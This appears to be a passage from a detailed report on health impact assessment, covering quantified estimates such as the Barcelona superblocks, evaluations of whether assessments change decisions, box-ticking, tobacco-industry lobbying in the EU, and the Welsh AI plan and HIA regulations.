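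| Physical activity | About 65,000 people switch from cars and motorcycles | 36 (26–50) |
| Total | | 667 (235–1,098) |

A reader can roughly check the first row. The relative risk of death was 1.02 for every ten-microgram increase, so a fall of 11.5 micrograms means about 2.2% fewer deaths, or about 330 a year. Mueller and colleagues calculated the effect for each superblock separately and got 291.

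These exposures are easier to study than a raise. Instruments can measure gas, noise and heat, and many studies have examined how each affects mortality. But the future levels in the table all came from models or assumptions. Much depends on the projection in the city's mobility plan that car and motorcycle trips would fall by 19.2%. The plan also included other measures to promote public transport, walking and cycling, so superblocks alone would probably not achieve the whole reduction.

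The causal link is least certain for the largest pathway, nitrogen dioxide. The range for its relative risk, 0.99 to 1.06, includes 1.00, or no effect, and fine particles from the same exhausts may cause some of the damage that studies attribute to the gas. Using an earlier pooled estimate of 1.04 would raise the estimate from 291 deaths to 570.

The heat estimate of 101 to 137 deaths is less precise than it looks, because the range doesn't include uncertainty about the amount of cooling. Mueller and colleagues assumed 1°C, half of what a simulation of one central superblock had suggested.

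They also warn that the total may count some deaths twice, since green space may save lives partly by encouraging exercise and reducing pollution, noise and heat. The rule for combining independent fractions doesn't correct for this overlap, and it would remove only about ten of the 667 deaths because each fraction is small. Four of the authors worked at the agency that designed the superblocks, which is a reason to have someone else check the traffic assumption, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

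### Uncertainty along the chain

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to repeat the calculation with low and high inputs. Suppose planners in the noise example expect exposure to rise to between 25% and 40%, and studies put the relative risk between 1.2 and 1.8. The two low values give 96 extra cases a year and the two high values give 1,379. The high estimate is about 14 times the low one, even though neither input range looks very wide.

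The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, and Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for every input from its plausible range, with likelier values drawn more often. The results show how probable different outcomes are. An assessor might then report a 90% chance of more than 10 deaths, a 50% chance of more than 30 and a 10% chance of more than 50.

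Uncertainty still grows with each link. Suppose a pathway has three links, and the true size of each could be half or double the best estimate. If all three errors were in the same direction, the final estimate could be eight times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range is roughly a third to three times the best estimate. But errors often aren't independent. A team that is optimistic about one link may well be optimistic about the next.

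Veerman's study of European farm policy shows what a simulated range can leave out. When prices fell, the European Union paid to take fruit and vegetables off the market, and most of this produce was destroyed. Veerman estimated that if shops sold it instead, people in the Netherlands would eat about 1.8% more fruit and vegetables, or an extra 5 to 6 grams a day. This would prevent the loss of about 1,930 DALYs a year and raise life expectancy by 3.8 days for men (range 2.2 to 5.9) and 2.6 days for women (1.5 to 4.2).

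The simulation covered uncertainty about the relative risks and the amount of extra food. It assumed that farmers would keep growing as much at lower prices, which they probably wouldn't, so Veerman presents the results as a maximum. It also assumed that most of the extra food would go to people who already ate plenty. When he assumed instead that all of it would go to the people who ate least, the health gain was 75% larger.

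In Veerman's case studies, the effect of a policy on exposure was often much more uncertain than the effect of exposure on health. The same is true of the Barcelona traffic forecast, of the park redesign in Douglas's guidance, and probably of most indirect effects.

Where studies are missing, assessors sometimes ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. Veerman used it to estimate how much television food advertising adds to children's weight. Few of the 33 people he approached replied, so he couldn't rule out bias. Still, he argues that a structured survey of experts can be better than a guess by a few authors or blind faith in a single study.

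Experts can also judge how likely a link is to be causal. Rigaud and colleagues describe a study of chemicals that interfere with hormones. When a panel judged a link 50% likely to be causal, the simulation counted it in half its runs. This is a sensible way to treat suspected harms, which assessors otherwise tend to count in full or ignore. Rigaud and colleagues argue that ignoring them usually makes the total too low, because suspected environmental hazards turn out to be real more often than they turn out to be false alarms. The same may not be true of social or technological hazards.

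### Rating effects in words

Many effects that HIAs consider have no usable exposure-response function. For example, nobody has a curve that links "feeling less safe in the neighbourhood" to heart attacks, and most effects of an AI release would probably lack such a curve too. In these cases, assessors rate the direction, likelihood and severity of each effect in words and note who would bear it, much as Public Health Wales did for climate change.

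For the noise scheme, an entry might read "harmful, probable, moderate for most residents but severe for people with heart disease, and concentrated in cheap flats along the main road." A planner can use this to decide where to put the noise barriers, but not to judge whether the harm outweighs the benefit of fewer road accidents.

*Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* (Green, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) compares two health impact assessments of the first lockdown, one in Scotland and one in Wales, that used this approach. Five authors wrote the Scottish assessment in a week, just before the lockdown began. They described each effect's severity and direction and estimated roughly how many people it would reach. The Welsh team took until 11 May, interviewed 15 stakeholders, and also rated each effect's likelihood and duration.

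The two teams sometimes gave opposite ratings. The Scottish team expected homeless people to suffer because support services would be disrupted and they had nowhere to isolate, while the Welsh team expected them to benefit because emergency shelter could end street sleeping. Both could be right, and a single rating for "homeless people" would leave out one of the effects.

Assessors can also calculate a scenario, which falls between a full calculation and a description in words. When they can't predict how many people a policy will reach, they can still work out the health effect if it reached everyone. If even that maximum is small, they can safely give the pathway less attention. If it is large, the policy's reach is the unknown most worth investigating, though the maximum is still not a forecast.

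### The dispute over numbers

*Health Impact Assessment and advocacy* (Veerman, Bekker and Mackenbach) distinguishes two broad schools of health impact assessment (HIA). Practitioners of "tight scope" HIA rely on measurement and want accurate, credible predictions. Practitioners of "broad scope" HIA draw on people's own perceptions of risk and put democracy and equity first. The schools disagree about whether a typical HIA should try to produce numbers, and few HIAs did when Veerman wrote his thesis.

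Veerman argues for numbers partly because they separate large effects from small ones and let a decision-maker weigh gains against losses. He also thinks they get more attention. He notes that the Dutch government often changes or even abandons economic plans when the models of its official forecasting bureau predict bad results. This gives his view some support, but an HIA team usually lacks the bureau's official role. The Dutch health ministry, however, waited for Veerman's own estimates on food advertising to children and then decided not to act on them directly.

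Critics reply that quantifying effects favours those researchers know how to measure. The Barcelona study supports this. Its total of 667 covers five physical pathways and leaves out social contact, mental health, children's play and everyone under 20. Mueller and colleagues therefore think the true benefit is larger. But they also warn that improved streets could push up rents and force poorer residents out, or that traffic could move to deprived areas. Readers who see only the headline figure won't know that it leaves out these harms too.

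A single total can also conceal who is harmed, as North Tyneside's net scores could. This is a problem with how people report the numbers more than with the numbers themselves. Bhatia and Katz reported results by family income and showed that poorer workers would gain most. *Informing Investment to Reduce Inequalities*, a Scottish modelling study, estimated each policy's total effect and its effect on the gap between richer and poorer areas. A living wage improved health the most and narrowed the gap slightly. More walking and cycling to work improved health a little but widened the gap. A description in words could have missed this widening, because most people think of cycling as simply healthy. Such breakdowns need data that often don't exist, and Kim and colleagues say the field needs better methods for showing how effects differ between groups.

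Veerman cites a British discussion group's view that calculating an effect's size wastes time when the remedy is obvious as soon as assessors identify the effect. Veerman adds that a number with an unknown margin of error merely conceals ignorance. Both points seem right. Calculation is most useful when a decision depends on size, for instance when a safeguard is costly or when a decision would help one group but harm another. Even then, the report should present the total alongside a list of the effects it leaves out.

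### Have the predictions come true?

Green and colleagues looked for earlier studies that compared an HIA's predictions with what happened after the policy took effect, and found none. They checked the two lockdown assessments against data up to December 2021 and found that most of the predicted effects had occurred in the expected direction. Incomes fell, loneliness rose, and pupils from poorer homes lost more schooling.

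This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Most people would have predicted that a lockdown would increase isolation, and the Welsh team was writing when the first effects were visible. Green and colleagues didn't test whether the severity ratings were correct, and they had worked on the assessments they were judging. Their scoring was also generous. The summary table marks as confirmed both the Scottish team's warning of possible unrest and the Welsh team's prediction of less crime, although neither country had significant unrest. Both teams also expected older people's mental health to suffer most, but younger people reported more anxiety and loneliness.

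*Validating health impact assessment* (2007) compared a new hypermarket's effects on local people's diets in a deprived part of Glasgow with the effects an assessor would have predicted from previous studies. The actual effects were different. A single case isn't enough to tell how often such predictions are wrong, but most HIAs rely on evidence from other places in the same way.

*Validity of predictions in health impact assessment* (Veerman, Mackenbach and Barendregt, 2007) gives practical reasons for the shortage of such tests, including long delays, people moving away, poor data, and the possibility that a prediction may change what happens next. If a council reads a forecast of 455 extra heart patients and builds noise barriers that prevent some of those cases, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without the barriers. Assessors usually have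 to settle for showing that they applied sound methods correctly and that the chain of causes is plausible.

*Environmental and health effects of the Barcelona superblocks* evaluated the city's first three superblocks. Residents and workers reported better wellbeing and sleep, and air quality improved where traffic fell. The study was too small to test a forecast of 667 deaths, but it was relevant to the forecast's assumption about traffic, because in one superblock the same street changes calmed traffic in one area but not in another.

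## Do health impact assessments change decisions or improve health?

People who promote HIA claim that it changes decisions, changes how officials think and cooperate, and improves health. There is fairly good evidence that some HIAs change decisions, weaker evidence that they have lasting effects on attitudes and cooperation, and almost no direct evidence that they improve health. Researchers can use interviews and documents to show that a report altered a plan. To show that the altered plan made anyone healthier, they would have to follow residents for years and compare them with similar people elsewhere.

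### How evaluators classify the results

The effectiveness of a health impact assessment is usually classified by whether decision-makers took proper account of the findings and whether the decision changed. This classification comes from a European research project whose results were published in *The Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessment* (Wismar, Blau and colleagues, 2007).

| | Decision changed | Decision did not change |
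|---|---|---|
| **Findings properly considered** | Direct effectiveness: because of the HIA, decision-makers modified, postponed or dropped the proposal | General effectiveness: they became more aware of health, gave reasons for not following the advice, or had no serious harm to correct |
| **Findings not properly considered** | Opportunistic effectiveness: they would have made the same decision anyway | No effectiveness: they ignored or dismissed the HIA |

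A low rate of direct effectiveness isn't necessarily a sign of failure, because an HIA that correctly finds little harm may have nothing to change. But "general effectiveness" also covers cases that were hardly a success for the people harmed, in which officials read about a serious harm, explained why they would accept it, and went ahead.

The line between direct and opportunistic effectiveness is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what would have happened without the HIA.

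### How often do decisions change?

In Wismar and colleagues' project, 21 research teams found 470 documented HIAs in 19 countries. They studied 17 cases closely, interviewing three to six people about each. Only nine of the 17 were HIAs in the strict sense. Three were other assessments that covered health, and five used only elements of HIA.

Almost all the cases had some effect, but none stopped a project. The changes varied greatly in size. An environmental assessment of Berlin's new airport led to a ban on night flights, which reduced the airport's chances of competing with Frankfurt and Munich. An HIA of a Lithuanian seaport led to extra noise protection but hardly affected the main plan. The teams had looked for cases with some potential to be effective, because they wanted to test the claim that HIA doesn't work. Their results therefore show that HIA sometimes works, but can't be used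 to estimate how often.

Haigh, Baum and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making*, came closer to a full count. They identified 55 HIAs completed in Australia and New Zealand between 2005 and 2009, and received questionnaires about 48 of them from the people who had carried them out. They also interviewed 33 people about 11 HIAs chosen as case studies. They rated 31 of the 48 HIAs (65%) as directly effective, 11 as generally effective, three as opportunistic and three as having no effect.

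The 65% is less impressive than it sounds because each HIA received the highest rating that any part of it had earned. One accepted recommendation was enough for a "direct" rating, even if officials ignored all the others. Nobody reported that an HIA had led to a decision being withdrawn or postponed.

For *An Evaluation of Health Impact Assessments in the United States, 2011–2014* (2015), Bourcier, Charbonneau and colleagues studied 23 HIAs in 16 states and interviewed 166 people, including 47 decision-makers. In 11 of the 23 cases (48%), decision-makers said their decisions would have been markedly different without the HIA. One state official, for instance, said an HIA had influenced his decision to include urban forests in plans for carbon emissions.

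*Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared these three evaluations with two others. Together the five covered about 200 HIAs. In one of the other two, the US Environmental Protection Agency used internet searches to trace what had happened after 81 American HIAs. It found direct effects in 30, which is 37% of the sample but 60% of the 50 HIAs whose effects the agency could trace. The other, by Davenport and colleagues, reviewed 88 mostly European HIAs.

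Dannenberg concludes that some HIAs directly influence decisions but that projects are rarely cancelled as a result. An HIA is much more likely to change a project's details than to prevent it. He gives two exceptions, in which HIAs helped to stop a proposed solid waste facility and proposed restrictions on rental housing vouchers.

### A ban on night work at King's Cross

One of Wismar and colleagues' clearest examples is the HIA of the King's Cross redevelopment in London. Local people helped prompt the HIA, which included homeless people, drug users and sex workers on the same footing as other residents. Some of the area's poorest residents lived on an estate very close to the construction site.

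A central issue was whether work on the site could continue around the clock. The Primary Care Trust, the local health service body, gave evidence at the planning inquiry, and the authorities decided against 24-hour working. The HIA also identified problems with emergency planning, and the proposals changed in response. Wismar and colleagues attribute both changes directly to the HIA.

This is more convincing than an official's general recollection that a report was useful, because the health evidence went to a formal inquiry before the decision, and the decision concerned a specific condition. But the authorities might have restricted night-time building noise anyway, since it is an obvious nuisance. Wismar and colleagues also say the decision benefited residents' health, but their project did not measure health outcomes.

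The record of adoption is clearer for a bicycle and pedestrian plan in Clark County, Washington. Dannenberg reports that the final plan fully adopted eight of the HIA's 11 recommendations and partly adopted the other three. As a result, health and equity became criteria for choosing which projects to build. Comparing recommendations with a finished plan relies less on memory than interviews do. But people associated with the original HIA carried out this evaluation, and the planners might have had the same ideas without the HIA.

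### What would have happened anyway?

None of these evaluations compared proposals with an HIA to similar proposals without one. They relied mainly on asking participants or reading documents. John Kemm, who wrote the opening chapter of Wismar and colleagues' book, thinks asking decision-makers how the HIA influenced them is probably the best evaluators can do.

Participants' answers can at least be checked against one another. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 10 of 43 respondents thought the same changes would have happened without the HIA. Yet Haigh, Baum and colleagues classified only three HIAs as opportunistic, so they must have put at least seven of those ten in other categories. If all ten were among the 31 "direct" cases, only 21 of the 48 HIAs (44%) would have affected the decision by the respondents' own account.

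Bourcier and colleagues' figure is stronger because it comes from the people who made the decisions. But some were recalling events from years earlier, and they couldn't always say how much health had mattered compared with cost or politics. Decision-makers who agree to be interviewed about an HIA may also overstate its influence out of politeness.

In a separate survey of practitioners by Bourcier and colleagues, 87% of the 144 respondents named influence on decisions among the most important outcomes they expected from an HIA, but only 19% reported it as a type of success they had observed. The gap may be exaggerated, because respondents could evidently choose several expected outcomes and may have named fewer successes. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most HIAs change decisions.

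The choice of cases probably inflates the results too. Bourcier and colleagues drew their sample partly from HIAs that experts considered successful in some respect, and 14 of the 23 had received money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which also commissioned the evaluation. Haigh, Baum and colleagues admit that their sample was biased towards "the winners", since people may not finish or report unsuccessful HIAs. The evaluations also aren't fully independent. Dannenberg co-wrote two of the five evaluations he compared, and ten HIAs appear in both American samples.

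Generous scoring is another problem, as a review of American energy and mining projects shows. Nkyekyer and Dannenberg (2018), in *Use and effectiveness of health impact assessment*, found 30 HIAs and selected five that had visible effects on decisions. They rated four of the five as directly effective:

- At Wishbone Hill, Alaska, the state considered the HIA when it renewed a coal-mining permit, and the final permit included new wells for monitoring water.
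- In Illinois, an electricity company's revised plan for smart meters included a customer education programme, which the HIA had recommended. The plan didn't mention the HIA, and Nkyekyer and Dannenberg accept that regulators might have approved it anyway.
- At Battlement Mesa, Colorado, a company got permits to drill for gas near the community but not within it. The HIA never got beyond a second draft.
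- In Hermosa Beach, California, residents voted against a proposal for 30 oil wells after the city had commissioned an HIA to inform them.

The Hermosa Beach rating is especially doubtful. It treats the result of the vote as a direct effect of the HIA, but the HIA's coming first doesn't show that it caused the result. The HIA concluded that, with safeguards, the project would have no substantial effect on the community's health. Its discussion of spills and blowouts, which it described as unlikely but potentially deadly, may have alarmed voters. But they also had an environmental report and a cost-benefit analysis, and most residents who answered an earlier survey were already worried about health.

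Wishbone Hill is better evidence, though the change to the coal mine was modest, just a few monitoring wells. Together, the evaluations are strong evidence that HIAs sometimes affect decisions. But they can't establish what share of all HIAs do, and the published rates are probably too high.

### Changes in thinking and cooperation

Many participants consider an HIA worthwhile even when it doesn't change the proposal. Bourcier and colleagues found that 17 of the 23 HIAs they studied created or strengthened working relationships, and 16 helped people see how health was connected to seemingly unrelated issues. In one case, a county's public health and planning departments created a shared staff position. In another, a federal official began asking for a health analysis of every plan he worked on.

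European participants described similar effects. An HIA of farm policy in Slovenia opened new lines of communication between the ministries responsible for food and health. In Ireland, a council discovered that it and the health service were doing similar work in schools on road safety and on walking or cycling to school.

These effects matter because a planner who has learned to think about health may make many better decisions later. But these effects are harder to verify than a change to a document. A shared job is a concrete result, while "greater awareness" may be little more than goodwill after successful meetings. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 40 of 48 respondents said that decision-makers were more aware of HIA afterwards, but awareness of the procedure doesn't show that officials gave health more weight in their next decision.

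It is also unclear how much of this depends on HIA, since any project that brought planners and doctors together for several months might improve their relationship. *What makes health impact assessments successful?* (Haigh, Harris and colleagues, 2015), which comes from the same Australian and New Zealand research, reports that some participants thought HIA worked better than ordinary joint meetings because each meeting had a purpose and led towards recommendations. This is plausible, but the only evidence is their comparison with past experience.

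Evaluators disagree somewhat about how much these indirect benefits should count. Haigh, Baum and colleagues want evaluations to cover more than decisions, because relationships and learning may have a greater long-term effect. They also warn that teams concentrating on relationships could neglect the analysis of health effects. Very few HIAs will fail if participants' learning alone is enough to count as success.

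### Do people become healthier?

The most relevant review is *Evidence for the effectiveness of health impact assessment in spatial planning* (Blank, Hock and colleagues, 2025). It looked for studies published between 2012 and 2023 on HIA in British planning, which covers decisions about housing, roads and land use. The reviewers screened 5,117 records from academic searches and examined 58 reports from outside the academic literature. Nineteen studies met their criteria, but none allowed them to link the use of HIA to health outcomes.

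This doesn't mean that researchers looked for better health and failed to find it, because most of the 19 studies were about what helps or hinders an HIA, such as cooperation between planners and health staff. Some covered other kinds of assessment. One, by Mueller and colleagues, estimated how many people in Bradford died early because of pollution, noise, inactivity and lack of green space, but didn't test whether an HIA reduced those deaths. Another was Dannenberg's synthesis, so the review is partly based on the same evidence as the evaluations of decisions. Dannenberg had looked for evaluations of health outcomes around the world and found none.

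The lack of studies is understandable. Suppose an HIA persuades a council to add a cycle path. To show that the HIA improved health, researchers would need to show that the council wouldn't have built the path otherwise and that residents are healthier than they would have been without it. Each requires a separate comparison, and there may be no similar neighbourhood to compare with. Long delays and people moving away also make this difficult, just as they make an HIA's predictions hard to check. According to one study in Blank and colleagues' review, even ten years is early to judge the health effects of planning.

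The effect may also be too small to detect, even if the path is well worth building. If the district had 200 heart attacks a year and the path prevented two of them (invented figures), the ordinary variation from year to year, often a dozen or more, would hide the reduction.

Wismar and colleagues decided not to measure health outcomes, partly for these practical reasons. They also argue that HIA is meant to support decisions, and that officials may knowingly choose a less healthy option because they value something else more, in which case it would be unfair to blame the assessors for the resulting illness. But if the purpose of HIA is better health, evidence that officials read the reports can't be enough to justify the expense.

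Researchers could assess indirectly whether an HIA improved health. If documents show that an HIA led to a cycle path, and good studies show that such paths increase cycling and that cycling prevents disease, the HIA probably improved health a little. Dannenberg suggests measuring intermediate results, such as exercise or diet, instead of waiting for changes in disease. This seems the most practical approach, although it relies partly on the same kind of causal chain used to make predictions in HIAs, and few researchers have checked those predictions.

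Blank and colleagues think a legal requirement may have to come before better evidence. England doesn't require HIA in planning, some officials see it as a burden on top of the assessments the law requires, and following up the recommendations is optional. As a result, England produces little of the information researchers need to evaluate HIA, and the lack of evidence makes it harder to argue for a requirement. Blank and colleagues suggest that a requirement, together with careful studies of short-term and long-term effects, might break this cycle.

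A weakness of their argument is that a government would have to impose a procedure before anyone has shown that it improves health. Introducing the requirement in stages would help, because a rule that applied everywhere at once would leave no places without HIA for comparison. The Welsh requirement that starts in April 2027 might let researchers compare Welsh areas with similar English ones, though the two countries differ in other ways. A requirement could also produce assessments that nobody intends to use.

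### What successful assessments have in common

All five evaluations in Dannenberg's synthesis linked success to involving people with a stake in the decision. Four mentioned finishing in time. Three mentioned clear, feasible recommendations, and three mentioned support from decision-makers. No single factor guaranteed success.

In Bourcier and colleagues' study, the most frequently reported factor was choosing the right proposal to assess (19 of the 23 cases). Practitioners advised checking whether an issue already had momentum and whether the team had a relationship with the decision-makers. This is sensible, but it means that success rates partly reflect how receptive the decision-makers already were. An HIA aimed at a hostile or indifferent decision-maker would probably do worse.

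Involving the decision-makers' own staff can help with details that outsiders would miss. Haigh and colleagues describe an HIA in which a councillor advised the team to keep the idea of "good neighbourliness" but express it differently, because the phrase would be an obstacle. They found that the most useful participants were often senior managers who knew the system and could get things done, even if they didn't make the final decision. But Davenport and colleagues point out that working closely with decision-makers may compromise the assessors' independence.

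There is little evidence about how HIAs work inside companies. One of the European cases was an HIA of a Spanish company's plan to restrict smoking at work. Managers thought the policy would work only if employees took part directly, and gave them the power to veto it. Employees' opinions helped determine the final rules. But the company was already considering a policy to protect health, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when an HIA threatens a profitable product.

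These lists of success factors are based mostly on what participants in successful HIAs believed had helped. Without more failures for comparison, we can't easily tell which factors mattered. For example, Nkyekyer and Dannenberg suggest that attention to equity and community concerns may make HIAs more effective, because three of the four cases that addressed both were directly effective. But they also rated the fifth case, Hermosa Beach, directly effective even though it did not meet their standard for equity. Five cases chosen for their visible effects can't show whether attention to these concerns makes HIAs more effective.

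The most familiar advice is about timing. Guides usually tell assessors to start early enough to influence the proposal, but not so early that there is nothing definite to assess. Some European cases support starting early. A Hungarian team finished its pilot HIA on access to public buildings a year after the relevant law took effect, too late to influence it. Wismar and colleagues think the Lithuanian seaport HIA had limited influence because it came after substantial investment in planning.

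Haigh and colleagues agree that doing an HIA earlier is generally better, but they question whether there is a single right moment. The HIAs they studied were often badly timed, yet some of the late ones still had an effect. In one case, the team realised after scoping that it was too late to change a strategy, so it examined how the strategy would be carried out instead. In another, a local councillor stopped the proposal while the HIA was under way. The team turned to the parts that could still be influenced, and the organisations involved agreed to use its recommendations in their regular policies.

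Haigh and colleagues call this "proactive positioning", meaning that assessors look for or create opportunities to influence a decision and adapt the HIA when circumstances change. The idea is useful, but it is easier to recognise in hindsight than to follow as a rule. It works best when a decision has several stages. About 40% of the HIAs in their sample concerned land use, where officials still have many choices to make after they approve a plan. A late HIA is much less useful when the main choice is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

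## When does the assessment become box-ticking?

An assessment is box-ticking when it is done to satisfy a requirement and has no real chance of changing the decision. One can test for this by imagining that the assessors had found a serious harm on their last day of work. If nobody would have had to respond, or nobody could still have changed the plan, the assessment was box-ticking, however good the report. This is a better test than whether the decision changed, because an unchanged decision doesn't prove box-ticking.

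### How an assessment stops mattering

The simplest cause of box-ticking is starting the assessment after the decision has been made. Once a proposer has signed contracts and announced a date, only easy changes are left, and an assessor who knows this has a reason to recommend only those.

Another cause is that the proposer writes the assessment. This is partly sensible, since the proposer usually knows most about the plan, but they also want it to go ahead. They can produce a reassuring report without lying, by describing the benefits in detail and the harms vaguely, or by comparing the plan with an unusually bad alternative.

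Health may also be one line in a wider form that covers subjects such as the economy, equality and the environment. A single form avoids duplication, but it encourages officials to write a sentence in every box. Health effects are often indirect and rarely quantified, so they are easy to overlook beside a precise estimate of costs.

Finally, the assessment may become box-ticking because its report has no consequences. If officials don't have to respond to the recommendations, they can ignore them without giving a reason. If nobody later checks the forecasts against what happened, assessors face no embarrassment for vague or careless ones and can reuse the wording next time.

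### Health in the European Commission's assessments

The European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, assesses the likely effects of its major proposals. In 2003 it replaced separate assessments of different subjects with a single assessment, according to The Evaluation Partnership's *Evaluation of the Commission's Impact Assessment System* (2007).

Ståhl (2010), in *Is Health Recognized in the EU's Policy Process?*, studied half of the Commission's assessments from 2006, 48 reports by 17 departments. Ten of them (21%) did not refer to human health, public health or health systems. The others usually mentioned health when describing the problem or analysing effects, but seldom when setting out the policy options, comparing them, or planning how to monitor the results.

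The 21% may include proposals that had little to do with health. The neglect of health in comparing options is more worrying, because that part of the report bears most directly on the decision. A department could note that a policy would affect people's health and then choose between versions of it on other grounds.

*Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) cites a different review, of 137 assessments from 2005 and 2006, which found that more than half did not contain the word "health". The two results are hard to reconcile. If 48 reports were half of the 2006 total, about 96 of the 137 came from 2006 and only about 41 from 2005. Even if none of those 41 mentioned health, at least 28 of the 2006 reports (29%) must have lacked the word too. The reviewers probably counted differently. Counting words is also a crude test, since a report can mention health only to dismiss it.

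The EU's treaty already required a high level of health protection in all EU policies, and some lawyers and health specialists read this as a duty to carry out HIAs. The Commission's assessments still focused mostly on economic effects.

### Why a tobacco company wanted impact assessments

Smith and colleagues also investigated who had lobbied for this kind of assessment. They reviewed almost 6,800 internal documents that lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release. Nearly all came from British American Tobacco (BAT), and 714 concerned its attempts to influence European rule-making. The researchers also interviewed 16 people, half of them current or former Commission staff.

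In the mid-1990s British American Tobacco (BAT) was worried about bans on smoking in public places and on tobacco advertising. Its managers believed such bans would be harder to introduce if governments first had to show how large the risk was and that the benefits justified the costs. A consultancy advised BAT to lobby for this requirement through a front organisation and to recruit other big companies. It also warned that the plan could backfire, because environmental campaigners might use the same procedures.

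BAT went ahead, working with the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, which set up a forum on risk that attracted chemical, drug and food companies. In 1997 EU governments agreed to add a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam under which the Commission was to consult widely before proposing laws, and to keep burdens on businesses and others as low as the purpose of each law allowed. BAT called this an "important victory" in an internal document.

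Cost-benefit assessments suited BAT because a smoking ban costs businesses money immediately, and the companies hold the figures. The benefits, such as fewer cancers, arrive years later and are hard to express in money. A required procedure also gives opponents another way to challenge a law. Tobacco companies later attacked EU and British tobacco laws by claiming that officials had assessed the effects badly or consulted too little.

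The chemical industry had more success. When the Commission proposed strict new chemical safety rules in 2003, the industry paid consultants for its own assessments. One Commission department hired a firm, Arthur D. Little, that was already working on an assessment for the German chemical industry. The firm used the same methods for both clients, and its cost estimates were 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative ones. Smith and colleagues argue that industry assessments were crucial in weakening the final rules.

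There is strong evidence of what BAT tried to do, but weaker evidence that the EU's system would have been very different without it. The company's documents might exaggerate its influence. The European employers' federation had supported cost-benefit analysis since at least 1995, and the British government, which submitted the protocol, favoured impact assessment too. Smith and colleagues accept that some of these groups might have campaigned for impact assessment without BAT. They also found that the tobacco companies' challenges had so far only delayed EU tobacco laws.

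Some of these assessments influenced decisions a great deal, so "box-ticking" doesn't fully describe this case. Their influence came from the sections on business costs, while the health section was often nearly empty. An assessment that covers every kind of impact can therefore be worse for health than no assessment.

### What has changed in the EU

The counts of health references are about 20 years old, so they can't show how the Commission treats health today. Tobacco companies have remained interested in the process. They expected a later reform programme, "Smart Regulation", to increase their influence on health policy (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015, *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*). The EU still adopted a revised tobacco directive in 2014.

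More recently, the Commission has sometimes skipped the assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) covers three sets of proposals that the Commission called urgent and prepared without impact assessments or public consultations. They concerned large companies' duties to prevent social and environmental harm, migrant smuggling, and farm policy. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, objected that the Commission's idea of urgency was broad enough to cover anything its leaders chose. In one case, the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. She concluded that the failings together amounted to maladministration.

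The Commission insists that it had objective reasons to hurry. It also told the European Ombudsman that it had published its evidence in all three cases, once alongside the proposal and twice later. It has promised to record and explain future exemptions.

But the criteria for urgency that the Commission announced in April 2026 include a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The analysis that replaces a full assessment may also appear up to three months after the Commission adopts its proposal. Parliament and national governments can still use it to amend the proposal, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the analysis influenced the Commission's choice or was written to justify it. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, points out that the board that scrutinises the Commission's assessments has no power to judge whether a case is really urgent.

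These exemptions affect a lot of legislation. Regelrådet (2026), a Swedish council that examines regulation, counted ten packages of "simplification" laws in 2025 and complained that impact assessments were missing. An AI developer with several rivals could describe almost any release as urgent on similar grounds.

### The Welsh government's AI plan

The Welsh government has published an "integrated impact assessment" of its first AI plan, the *AI plan for Wales*, which aims to increase economic growth, teach people to use AI, and spread its use in public services. Officials conclude that the plan will not have a "substantial direct impact" in its own right, although they also call it "pivotal" to getting the most benefit from AI.

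They expect digital skills and well-designed services to help create a healthier society. But they name no specific health effect and no group whose health might suffer. They mention possible effects on workers, human rights and wider society without describing them. The most definite harm they describe is higher carbon dioxide emissions.

The published page contains only sections 1 and 8 of the form, so officials may have examined health in a section that isn't there. This is fairly likely. According to the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (2025), since 2018 officials have had to consider health, at least briefly, when developing any policy, but have had no duty to publish the result. Public Health Wales was also in a group that helped develop the AI plan. It would be unfair to conclude that nobody thought about health,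 but readers of the page can't check what they thought.

Any unpublished analysis may well be short. A brief assessment takes an official about 12 hours, plus two hours for a manager's review. The government carries out around 40 integrated assessments a year. It knows of at least four fuller HIAs in the three years to March 2025. At that rate, roughly one policy in 30 gets a fuller assessment.

The government says it gives so little detail because the plan only sets a direction. Other organisations will carry it out through separate projects, whose effects will be assessed "as necessary". This is partly convincing, because nobody can say much about how a hospital chatbot will affect patients before it is designed.

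However, some effects come from the plan as a whole. Suppose 20 public services each replace a telephone line with an AI assistant. Each team might correctly find that its change has little effect on health, even though a person who can't use the assistants would lose easy access to all 20 services. Only people assessing the overall plan would be likely to notice this. The words "as necessary" also don't specify who decides whether a project needs an assessment, or on what grounds.

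### The Welsh regulations

From 6 April 2027 a plan like this would probably need an HIA by law. *The Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (2025) cover 56 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards. Each must carry out an HIA when it is planning a "decision of a strategic nature" about the way it does its work. It has to:

- identify the groups whose physical or mental health the decision may affect;
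- assess the intended effects, and any unintended effects that it reasonably considers likely, taking account of social conditions and health inequalities;
- identify ways to reduce the harm or increase the benefit;
- publish the HIA as soon as is reasonably practicable after carrying it out.

The duty to look for unintended effects is valuable because a body that designs a policy for one purpose can easily overlook its side effects. But a body can leave out a severe effect if it reasonably considers that effect unlikely. This creates the same difficulty as the Irish scoping rule, especially for new technology.

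The trigger is also flexible, because each body decides for itself which decisions are strategic. In its guidance, the Welsh Government gives examples such as long-term plans, changes to public services, financial strategy and major purchases. Routine day-to-day decisions are exempt, so a body that wanted to avoid an HIA would have some room to call a decision routine.

The regulations do not require public bodies to consult anyone. The draft did, but the government removed that duty after feedback, to keep the process proportionate. However, another Welsh law still requires public bodies to take account of the importance of involving people.

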